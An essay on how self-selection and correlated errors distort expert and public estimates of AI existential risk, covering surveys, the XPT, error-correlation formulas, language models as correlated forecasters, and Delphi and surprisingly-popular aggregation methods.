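In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, mostly at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres. The first was how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people replied, about 38%, and the median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second.

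If half of the 44 respondents gave at least 20% on the first question, the share of all 117 people contacted who would have done so could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, depending on how those who did not reply would have answered. Bensinger checked whether his colleagues at MIRI had replied more readily than others. They made up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, so there was no sign of a large imbalance, although 17 of the 44 did not name an employer.

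Even with a perfect response rate, Bensinger's survey would not have shown what AI researchers in general believed, because nearly everyone he contacted had already chosen to work on the risk. These people still disagreed surprisingly widely, and their answers to the first question included 2% and 98%. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five of these organizations would put a similar risk above 10%. Among the respondents he could identify as members of that group, only 11 of 19 (58%) did.

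Another kind of selection may lower published estimates. A commenter compared the survey with about 15 earlier estimates, mostly from people at the same organizations, and found that the survey's averages would rank about fourth highest among them. Differences in the questions could explain this, but another commenter suspected that people avoid publishing high probabilities for fear of seeming strange. That commenter had noticed themselves giving lower probabilities when talking to people who might be put off.

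### An audience at Harvard

People who attend a talk on AI risk are even more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spent about 13 minutes summarizing the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

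In the survey, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints.

The median exaggerates the change because it can only jump from one range to the next. Fifty-four of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If they started at about the same average and none of them changed their minds, the average for all 129 people rose by 4.4 percentage points instead of 6.4.

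The AI researchers who answered the original version of the question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience's average was already 34 points higher than the researchers' before the talk began, a gap more than five times the rise during the event. Some of that gap must come from the different wording and from more than two years of progress in AI.

Kestin and Soares also asked their audience whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The two earlier polls used the same sentence, so wording can't explain this second gap.

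### Why sceptics leave the discussion

Selection also affects which arguments people hear. Sempere (2023) argues in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case for AI risk, while no community has put the same effort into the case against it. People who hear the case and put the risk at one in a million usually go and do something else, and those who stay become the specialists whom researchers survey.

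Sempere quotes a colleague in the forecasting group Samotsvety who compares this to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders have an answer to every common objection, and a fair-minded newcomer may conclude that they have won. The colleague adds that defenders of evolution had the same advantage over creationists, so an imbalance of effort doesn't show that a view is wrong, though it does make winning arguments poor evidence that the view is right.

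Something similar can happen when advocates answer sceptics individually. Sempere describes people who say that each newcomer doubts the case for a different reason, and that they can address each reason in conversation. Suppose ten newcomers raise ten unrelated objections, each with a 10% chance of defeating the case. An advocate can honestly tell each newcomer that their objection is probably wrong, and all ten may be convinced, even though there is a 65% chance that at least one of the objections succeeds.

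A commenter under Sempere's post replied that people have argued about AI risk for so long that few important considerations can remain undiscovered, so an imbalance of effort matters less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. The commenter added that readers can examine the arguments for themselves, but accepted that critics' efforts had been shallower, more like writing an editorial than working on the problem full-time. The reply is reasonable for someone with time to study the subject, but it doesn't help a reader who has only a survey median.

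Sempere was arguing against very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070. His own estimate was around 10%, so he did not think selection had created all of the concern.

### Knowledge or prior belief

People who study a danger may worry about it because of what they have learned. If the 200 worried specialists in the opening example were the only ones who had read the research closely, and they replied because they knew the subject, the replies would still be 71% "high", but that figure would be a better guide to the danger than the 20% among all specialists. The survey results would look the same whether people replied because of their knowledge or their prior beliefs.

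Comparing groups recruited in different ways provides some evidence.

| Group | How people entered the sample | Median risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Emails to conference authors; 15% replied | 5% |
| AI risk researchers, 2021 | Invitations to selected organizations; 38% replied | 20% and 30% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Referral by people in effective altruism | 25% at the start |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Came to a talk on AI risk | 50% before the talk |

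The highest estimates came from an audience in which only 10 of the 89 people called themselves experts. If knowledge were the main cause of worry, the professionals' estimates should have been higher than the audience's. The questions differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive, and the assumption that companies proceed unimpeded probably raised the audience's answers.

Before the talk, Kestin and Soares found no significant relationship between how much audience members had heard about AI risk and how high they thought it was. However, self-selection in who attended might have hidden one. People who knew nothing about the subject might come only if the book's title sounded plausible, while people who knew the debate well might come because they disagreed.

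Following people as they learn is a better test because it doesn't require comparing different groups. Among attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates after the talk and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, and they may also have been less able to judge what an advocate left out.

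The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration studied the arguments for much longer and barely changed their forecasts, which is evidence against the idea that anyone who looks closely will become worried. But the institute had picked them for their low forecasts, so we can't infer from them how a typical AI researcher would respond.

Another test is whether the worried groups know more about AI, and in the XPT they apparently did. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. For instance, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert expected $65 million. GPT-4 alone seems to have cost around $60 million.

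That advantage did not appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Short-run accuracy in the XPT also had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so differences in knowledge about AI progress probably explain little of the disagreement about catastrophe.

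Knowledge of AI can't explain why XPT participants who were worried about AI tended to worry about other risks too. The nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The gap on AI was similar, at eightfold, even though nuclear weapons have a much longer history. However, there were only 12 nuclear experts. People who find catastrophe plausible may be more likely to study it, whatever its cause. Superforecasters may also underestimate catastrophes of every kind.

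These comparisons suggest that prior outlook is a substantial part of the explanation, but none used randomly chosen people. A proper experiment would draw AI researchers at random from a list of conference authors and pay them enough that nearly all took part. Half would spend several weeks on the arguments about AI risk, and the rest would read about something unrelated. If the first group's estimates rose toward those of safety researchers, that would support the view that knowledge causes the worry. Sceptics would have to choose half of the first group's reading, because otherwise the experiment would reproduce the imbalance that Sempere describes.

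## How much evidence a set of correlated estimates contains

Copying, selective recruitment and shared sources all make forecasters likely to be wrong in the same direction. The *error correlation*, usually written ρ, measures how strongly two forecasters' errors go together over many questions. It is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict the other's. For two equally accurate people, it is 1 if they always miss in the same direction and by the same amount. An estimate of ρ lets us work out roughly how many independent estimates a group's average is worth.

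### The effective number of estimates

Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and none tends to be too high or too low. Each has an error variance, or average squared error, of σ². If every pair has the same error correlation, we can treat each person's error as the sum of two parts. One part is common to the whole group and has variance ρσ². The other is personal and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging does nothing to the common part, but the personal errors partly cancel, which divides their variance by n. Therefore

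variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of forecasters never exceeds 1/ρ, however many join. This result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's (1985) *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, which found that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low.

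| Error correlation | 5 estimates | 10 estimates | 50 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Fifty estimates with a correlation of 0.5 contain about as much evidence as two independent ones. If the errors of the 1,580 AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey had a correlation of only 0.1, the average of their answers would contain as much evidence as 9.9 independent estimates. Surveying ten times as many researchers would raise this only to just under 10, while halving the correlation would raise it to about 20.

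Real groups often contain camps whose members resemble one another more than they resemble outsiders. The formula still works for a plain average if we use the mean correlation over all pairs. Suppose five of ten forecasters repeat one source and the other five repeat another, unrelated source. The mean correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is 2, which matches the number of sources. If nine repeat the first source and one repeats the second, the effective number falls to 1.2, because a plain average gives the first source nine times the weight of the second.

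A reader can't calculate ρ for forecasts of AI catastrophe this century, because there is no outcome to check them against, and so has to judge how much of the possible error the forecasters would share. The formula also leaves out any lasting bias. If everyone tends to give dates five years too early, the average will also be five years too early, however many people contribute.

### Why correlated forecasters look more certain

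Errors that everyone shares don't make forecasters disagree. They move all the estimates up or down together, so only the personal errors affect the spread:

expected variance among the estimates = σ²(1 − ρ)

As estimates become more correlated, they move closer together while their average becomes less accurate. Suppose 50 people forecast the date of some AI milestone and each typically misses by 10 years. A reader who sees only the dates might assume the forecasters worked independently and calculate the average's margin of error by dividing the spread of the dates by the square root of 50.

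| Error correlation | Spread of dates (standard deviation) | Error the reader expects in the average | Actual typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 1.0 year | 7.1 years |
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 0.6 years | 9.0 years |

From the first row to the last, the error the reader expects falls by more than half, while the actual error grows sixfold. Economists look for this gap between expected and actual error when they compare forecasters' errors with their disagreement.

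Estimates can also agree closely because the question is easy. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, studied forecasts of the size of the US economy from the Philadelphia survey of economists. Forecasts for a year ahead were about four times as spread out as forecasts for the current quarter, and their averages were about a third as accurate. In the formula, σ is larger for the harder question, which increases both the spread and the error. As with the stock analysts, greater disagreement accompanied a less accurate average, the reverse of what the table would suggest.

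The spread of estimates depends on how difficult the question is and how much of their error forecasters share, so a reader who knows neither can't infer much from it. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, similarly found that how closely experts agreed did not predict how well their panel performed on questions with known answers.

Reia and Fontanari also found that the average forecast beat most of the economists in less than 70% of cases. When they replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no bias, the average beat most of them nearly every time.

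### Pooling probabilities

Averaging makes sense when each estimate is the truth plus some error. But a probability also reflects how much evidence a person has, and several people together may have much more evidence than any one of them. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision maker should combine estimates from experts whose evidence partly overlaps.

The calculation uses *likelihood ratios*. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the event were going to happen than if it weren't. We update on the evidence by multiplying the odds of the event by this ratio.

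Suppose four people start from a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. They have all read the same report, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Each also has a separate piece of private evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Each person therefore multiplies the starting odds by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, gets odds of 1 to 2 and says 33%.

A reader who treats the four answers as independent will multiply the starting odds by 4.5 four times. That gives odds of about 46 to 1, or 98%. But this counts the report four times. The correct calculation counts it once and each private discovery once:

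(1/9) × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 1.69

These odds correspond to a probability of 63%. Averaging the four answers gives 33%, which is too low. Averaging correctly counts the shared report once, but it also gives the four private discoveries the combined weight of one.

The answers alone aren't enough to determine which calculation is right. In each row of the next table, all four people start at 10% and report 33%.

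| Likelihood ratio of shared evidence | Likelihood ratio of each person's private evidence | Correct pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.5 | 6% |

In the last row, everyone has read the same persuasive argument, and each person has found a different reason to doubt its conclusion. No single doubt is enough to cancel the argument, so everyone reports a higher probability than they started with. But the four doubts combined outweigh the argument, so the group's probability should end up below 10%. Something like this could happen with AI risk if many people have read the same book and each has a different private objection.

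Because averaging undercounts private evidence, some forecasting researchers *extremize* the average, which means pushing it toward 0 or 1. The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the example with the report, the correct answer is 1.8 times as far from the starting 10% as each person's answer, measured in log-odds. The factor would have been 4 if the four people had shared no evidence, and 1 if they had shared all of it.

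*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) builds a statistical model on this idea. It reports that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing. The members' forecasts had converged and were probably already close to what someone with all the available information would have forecast.

Extremizing can also move the average in the wrong direction. The usual methods push it away from 50%, but the private evidence moved the four people up from 10%. Doubling the log-odds of their 33% average would lower it to 20%, when the correct answer is 63%.

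For AI risk, the pooled estimate depends heavily on the probability the experts started from. Doubling the log-odds of the XPT experts' 3% estimate would reduce it to about 0.1%. This might be reasonable if the experts had started near 50% and each found separate reasons to think extinction unlikely. But if they had started near zero and each found separate reasons to worry, the correct pooled estimate would be higher than 3%.

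The upper limit of 1/ρ doesn't apply to the example, because the person pooling the evidence knows how strong the shared report is and can count it once. If a hundred people each had private evidence with a ratio of 1.5, the pooled probability would be almost 100%, however much else they shared. Someone who sees only a list of numbers can't separate the report from the private discoveries, so any mistake in the report remains in the average.

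### Shared errors in the XPT and elsewhere

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations on the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, which could easily be chance. But the probabilities that experts and superforecasters gave to what happened show that both groups underestimated AI progress.

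| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Averaging the two forecasts gives $4.00, which is less accurate than the superforecasters' forecast alone, because errors in the same direction can't cancel.

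One surprise, how fast language models improved, could explain all four AI results, so they are not four separate tests of the forecasters. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening. If a single cause lay behind them, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters did badly either way, but a 2.3% chance would be much weaker evidence against them.

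The median forecast was still more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, so participants must have made many errors that they didn't share. But the median did not clearly beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the COVID-19 models that contributed to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined forecasts of cases between July 2020 and December 2022. The combined forecast had an error 34% below the benchmark. The paper calculates that unbiased models with uncorrelated errors would have reduced the error by 97%. That figure looks too high, because the average absolute error falls only with the square root of the number of models, so even 58 independent models, the most in its cluster analysis, would reduce the error by about 87%. The actual reduction was much smaller than either figure.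 In one cluster, 14 models had an average correlation of 0.86, which makes them worth about 1.15 independent models.

*Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, models how judgements become correlated when experts see the same facts but weight them differently. Suppose two people forecast AI progress from the growth of computing and from benchmark scores. One gives computing twice as much weight as benchmarks, and the other does the opposite. If the errors from the two trends are independent and similar in size, the forecasters' errors will have a correlation of 0.8, and their two forecasts together will contain only as much evidence as 1.1 independent ones.

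In Broomell and Budescu's model, careless mistakes lower the correlation between forecasters' estimates. A low correlation may therefore mean that forecasters are unreliable rather than that they know different things.

Broomell and Budescu also cite measured correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. These may not all be error correlations, since two experts' judgements can agree closely because both are accurate.

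### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer hundreds of questions without seeing one another's answers, so researchers can measure error correlations more easily in models than in people. These correlations also matter for human forecasts, because people who consult the same few models may make the same errors.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The three models come from different companies, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The most similar pair, GPT-4o and Claude, reached 0.82. Spiro says that the three are worth about 1.3 independent models, though the formula gives

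3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.18

Many of the questions resolved before developers trained the models, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro therefore set aside the 27% of questions on which all three models were correct and extremely confident. The correlation on the remaining 414 questions was 0.78, so memorized answers don't explain it.

Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human crowd members, a range from earlier research. The comparison would be more convincing if it used individual Metaculus forecasters on the same questions, because the correlation depends heavily on what people are forecasting and how researchers measure error.

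Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to the Metaculus crowd. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the community prediction before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved toward the models' forecasts. But those forecasts also helped predict the outcomes, so a crowd learning only from the news would also have moved that way.

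After allowing for movement toward the truth, Spiro found that the crowd had moved about 2% of the way toward the models' forecasts, which could have been chance. The study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. By the usual calculation, raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,300 questions, more than the 500 or so that Spiro suggests would be enough.

Still, the result is evidence against a large effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3% to 7%, far below the 39% that people in advice experiments move toward the advice on average. The crowd as a whole evidently did not treat language models as a trusted adviser in those three months. However, the study measured the influence of models that Spiro queried in 2025, not of the ChatGPT available to forecasters at the time. Forecasters' habits may also have changed since.

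Some errors probably also passed from people to models. On questions resolved before ChatGPT was released, the Metaculus crowd and the models both overestimated the probability of technology events by about 25 percentage points. Across five subject areas, the correlation between the crowd's bias and the models' was 0.87. Five subject areas are too few to establish much, and the pattern disappeared on later questions. But models learn from what people write, so a model that agrees with a human forecaster may be repeating an assumption they share.

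### How luck inflates the correlation

Spiro measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All forecasters who gave probabilities between 0 and 1 therefore have negative errors if the event happened and positive errors if it didn't. This makes their errors correlate across events even if their mistakes are unrelated.

Suppose two people forecast a series of events that each have a true chance of 20%. Their estimates stray from 20% independently, typically by 10 percentage points. The variance of each person's own mistakes is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance of the outcomes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Because both people face the same outcomes, the correlation between their measured errors is

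0.16 / (0.16 + 0.01) ≈ 0.94

Their mistakes about the probability have a correlation of zero.

We can roughly correct Spiro's figure with the Brier scores, which are average squared errors. The models scored 0.183, 0.161 and 0.182, and the Metaculus crowd scored 0.084. After we remove each model's average bias, the models' error variance is about 0.163, of which about 0.125 is shared. If all of the crowd's 0.084 was luck that no forecaster could have avoided, subtracting it from both variances leaves 0.041 shared out of 0.079, a correlation of about 0.52. The three models would then be worth about 1.5 independent ones instead of 1.2. On the questions without suspected leaks, the same method gives a correlation of about 0.6.

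The crowd must also have made some mistakes, so luck probably accounts for less than 0.084, and the corrected correlation should be higher than 0.52. But if Spiro used community predictions from shortly before the questions resolved, the crowd had news that the models lacked. More of the models' error could then have been bad luck, and the correlation between their actual mistakes could be lower than 0.52.

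The 0.77 figure is the right one for estimating how much averaging the three models would improve their Brier score, because averaging can't remove luck. To judge whether the models reach their probabilities independently, the corrected figure is more appropriate.

Questions with exact numerical answers avoid the problem. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 freely available models to 529 questions about quantities that people can normally only guess at. They measured the errors in powers of ten. The correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.59 when the answers came from different models and 0.91 when they came from the same model. At these correlations, thirty answers contain as much evidence as about 1.65 independent answers if they come from different models and 1.1 if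 they come from one.

Repeated answers from one model to the same question scattered independently around that model's average answer. Collecting more answers therefore gave a more precise estimate of that average, but the average was usually far from the truth. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by 1.7%. If the answers had scattered around the truth, the typical error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

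Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers fell by 93%, while the error they shared hardly changed. Mixing five models of similar accuracy gave an error 6.6% lower than when each model worked only with its own copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. All 15 models were small, so larger systems may behave differently.

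### When difficult questions look like shared errors

Other studies record only whether each answer is right or wrong. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on questions that invite common misconceptions. Errors correlated at about 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models. Ten copies were therefore equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents correlated at 0.40 were equivalent to 2.2. Ten copies trading in a simulated prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone.

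Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one.

The correlation of 0.40 between different models is harder to interpret, because some questions are more difficult than others. Suppose everyone has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half. Two people who answer separately will still tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Their errors will have a correlation of 0.375, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found.

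Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to about 14,000 exam questions. Once they allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from how many models got a question wrong. If the models all share a misconception, a question that confuses only them will look difficult for everyone. When Jo and colleagues compared OpenAI's models only with one another, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added other companies' models, the correlation reappeared.

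Excess agreement therefore has no single correct value. But the cause of the agreement may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust a majority. On the hard questions in the example, each person is right only 30% of the time, so adding more people makes the majority more likely to be wrong, even though nobody copied anyone.

### Newer models

Spiro's models are now old, but newer ones also tend to make similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared five models on 113 Metaculus questions that resolved between May and July 2025. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave probabilities close to those of Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 differed more, as did an open model the researchers had trained for forecasting.

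The best combination of five forecasts had two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered accuracy the most, by about 1.7 points on Metaculus' Baseline score, which has a maximum of 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because either could largely replace the other.

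These differences are small, and Aitchison and colleagues chose the best combination on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so some of Grok 4's advantage could be chance. They also measured the similarity between forecasts rather than the correlation between their errors. This avoids the inflation that shared outcomes cause in error correlations, but two models may agree because both are right.

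Seven language models agreed even more closely about football in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), where their probabilities for 104 matches had an average correlation of 0.943. Some of this agreement arises because any sensible forecaster makes the stronger team the favourite. The models' Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546, and averaging the seven forecasts improved on a typical model's score by only 0.0047. By the diversity prediction theorem, averaging forecasts that hardly differ can't improve the score much.

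A very accurate model might also add little to what forecasters already know. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that takes some of its questions from prediction markets. *The Copier Line* tests whether any entrant did better on those questions than someone who just copied the market price. After correcting for its 527 comparisons, it found none that did. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. Such a strict correction could hide a small real advantage, but there is little evidence so far that either forecast would improve on the market price.

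## Ways to separate independent evidence from repeated opinion

Nobody can yet measure how correlated the errors are in forecasts about AI in 2100, but survey organizers can collect information about where the answers came from. They can record each person's estimate before anyone sees the others', ask what each person expects others to say, ask whom each person relied on, or trace the estimates to their sources and count each source once. Researchers have tested the first two methods on questions with known outcomes, but the last two are still supported mainly by argument.

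### Private estimates first

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, begins with private estimates. Rowe and Wright (2001) describe the classical procedure in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, and a facilitator sends everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. Experts outside that range may have to give their reasons, also anonymously. Everyone then answers again, and the process repeats until the answers stabilize, which generally takes about three rounds. The mean or median of the final answers is the group's forecast.

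Rowe and Wright found 16 studies that compared Delphi's final answers with a plain average of individual estimates, sometimes those from the panel's own first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12, less accurate in two and about the same in two, though only five of the 12 reported statistically significant gains. Delphi was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures.

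These comparisons don't show that seeing the median helped, because people who answer twice also have time to think again. A few experiments separated the two effects by asking a control group to answer repeatedly without feedback. Rowe and Wright conclude from these experiments that feedback, mostly just means or medians, made no difference or made the answers worse.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, shows how the median can mislead. He asked students questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, then showed them the group's median and the range of the middle half of their answers. When they answered again, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved away from it on 51 and stayed the same on 80. Dalkey compared how far students moved with how far they had been from the median and from the truth, and found that the "pull of the median" was much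 stronger than the pull of the true answer. He concluded that the answers had converged more than the gain in accuracy justified.

The groups improved partly because students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the truth is 110 and four people say 100, 120, 200 and 300, for an average of 180. If the first two keep their answers and the others move to 180, the average falls to 145, which halves the error. But this works only if the more accurate people are the ones who keep their answers. If the first two had moved to 180 and the others had kept theirs, the average would have risen to 215.

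Other people's reasons may be more useful to forecasters than their median forecast. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists other people's reasons, gave some only means and medians, and gave the rest nothing. The panellists who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved the most. Dalkey had found no benefit from sharing reasons, but he collected them only from students with unusually high or low answers, and students guessing at facts such as the number of telephones in Africa may not have had good reasons to share.

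Anonymity doesn't remove all pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panellists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status, though it can be a poor guide to expertise. *Delphi Critique* accuses the method of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Dalkey proposed telling each person only their percentile in the group, so that they had no median to aim at. But *Conducting Delphi surveys in medical education research* warns that comparing people individually with the group also creates pressure to conform.

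Organizers can measure this pressure by varying the feedback at random. *The CONSENSUS study*, a plan for choosing what cancer trials should measure, cites an earlier Delphi survey by Macefield and colleagues that used this method. Some participants saw only their own group's ratings, while others saw both groups' ratings. The difference in feedback changed how people, especially clinicians, voted in the next round. Organizers of an AI panel could likewise show half its members the experts' median and the other half the superforecasters' median.

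An analyst counting independent opinions should use the first-round answers, as in the XPT, even if the final ones are more accurate. But an answer given in private can still repeat a published estimate. In one of the studies where Delphi did not improve on a plain average, the panellists all had the same information, so they had nothing to teach one another. Experts who have all read Cotra's report before the first round are in a similar position.

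The main drawback of Delphi is the time it takes. Panellists tend to drop out after each round, and Rowe and Wright say it is unknown whether those who leave are the worst forecasters or just the busiest. An organizer who needs only independent estimates can save this time by stopping after the first round.

### Two numbers and a name

A survey can also ask for an independent impression, an all-things-considered view, and the names of the people who account for the difference. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, Clarke recommends that listeners ask how a person arrived at a date. In one of the post's model answers, the person has no independent view and doesn't know whom to defer to. An analyst who gets this answer knows not to count that person's date as a separate estimate.

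If people report only their all-things-considered view but say how much weight they gave a named source, an analyst can work backwards:

independent impression = (reported date − weight × source's date) / (1 − weight)

If someone gives half the weight to another person's forecast of 2050 and reports 2040, their initial estimate must have been 2030. This calculation becomes unreliable when people defer heavily. Someone who gives 90% of the weight to 2050 and reports 2048 also started from 2030, but if they had rounded 2049 down to 2048, their initial estimate would have been 2040. Asking people for both their initial estimate and their final forecast is therefore better.

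It is unclear whether people can tell the two numbers apart. The wheel of fortune experiment is a reason to doubt it, because subjects could not set aside a number they knew was random. An expert's date should be even harder to set aside, because it usually comes with arguments. A commenter under Clarke's post pointed out that such arguments have probably been filtered before anyone hears them, so a listener who checks every step of an argument for short timelines may still be trusting the speaker to have mentioned the best objections.

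An experiment could measure how much an expert's estimate influences people's supposedly independent impressions. Suppose people who see no expert estimate give an average date of 2050. A second group, chosen at random, sees an expert's date of 2035, then reports both their independent impressions and their all-things-considered views. The impressions average 2045 and the all-things-considered views average 2041. If people could fully exclude the expert's date from their impressions, the second group's impressions would also average 2050. Instead, they are 5 years earlier, which is a third of the 15-year gap between 2050 and the expert's date.

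A commenter under Clarke's post suggested a simpler survey in which effective altruists give a probability, see one from an expert, a professor in an unrelated field or a layperson, and then give their own again. This would show how much people defer and to whom, but it would not measure leakage unless participants also gave their independent impression afterwards. Either study would work best on unfamiliar questions, because most people who follow AI have already seen several predicted dates.

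Forecasters can avoid much of this problem by writing down their own impression before looking at anyone else's estimate. This takes only a few minutes, but it is too late for someone who has followed the debate for years. People may also be unwilling to name their sources. Another commenter spent a year asking people to name whose timelines they relied on and often got no answer.

### Predicting what other people will say

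With some methods, an analyst can look for widely shared information without asking people where their views came from. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer, and the analyst uses these predictions to correct the group's answer. Reciprocal scoring also uses such predictions, but to decide whom to pay.

In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer to a yes-or-no question, meaning the one that more people give than the group predicted. If 65% answer yes but the group predicted 75%, the rule picks no, because 35% answered no and the group predicted only 25%.

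The rule works when a misleading clue is widely known. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large and famous city. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg expect others to make this mistake, so they too predict many yes answers. People who wrongly say yes expect fewer people to say no than actually do. The predictions therefore overstate the number of yes answers.

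Suppose 85% of people would say yes to a question if the true answer were yes, but 65% would still say yes if it were no. Everyone knows these percentages and thinks the two cases equally likely before considering their own evidence. By Bayes' theorem, those whose evidence points to yes should expect about 76% to say yes, and those whose evidence points to no should expect 71%. If the true answer is no, 65% say yes, which is below the average prediction of between 74% and 75%, so the rule correctly picks no. If the true answer is yes, 85% say yes, which is above the average prediction of about 76%, so the rule picks yes.

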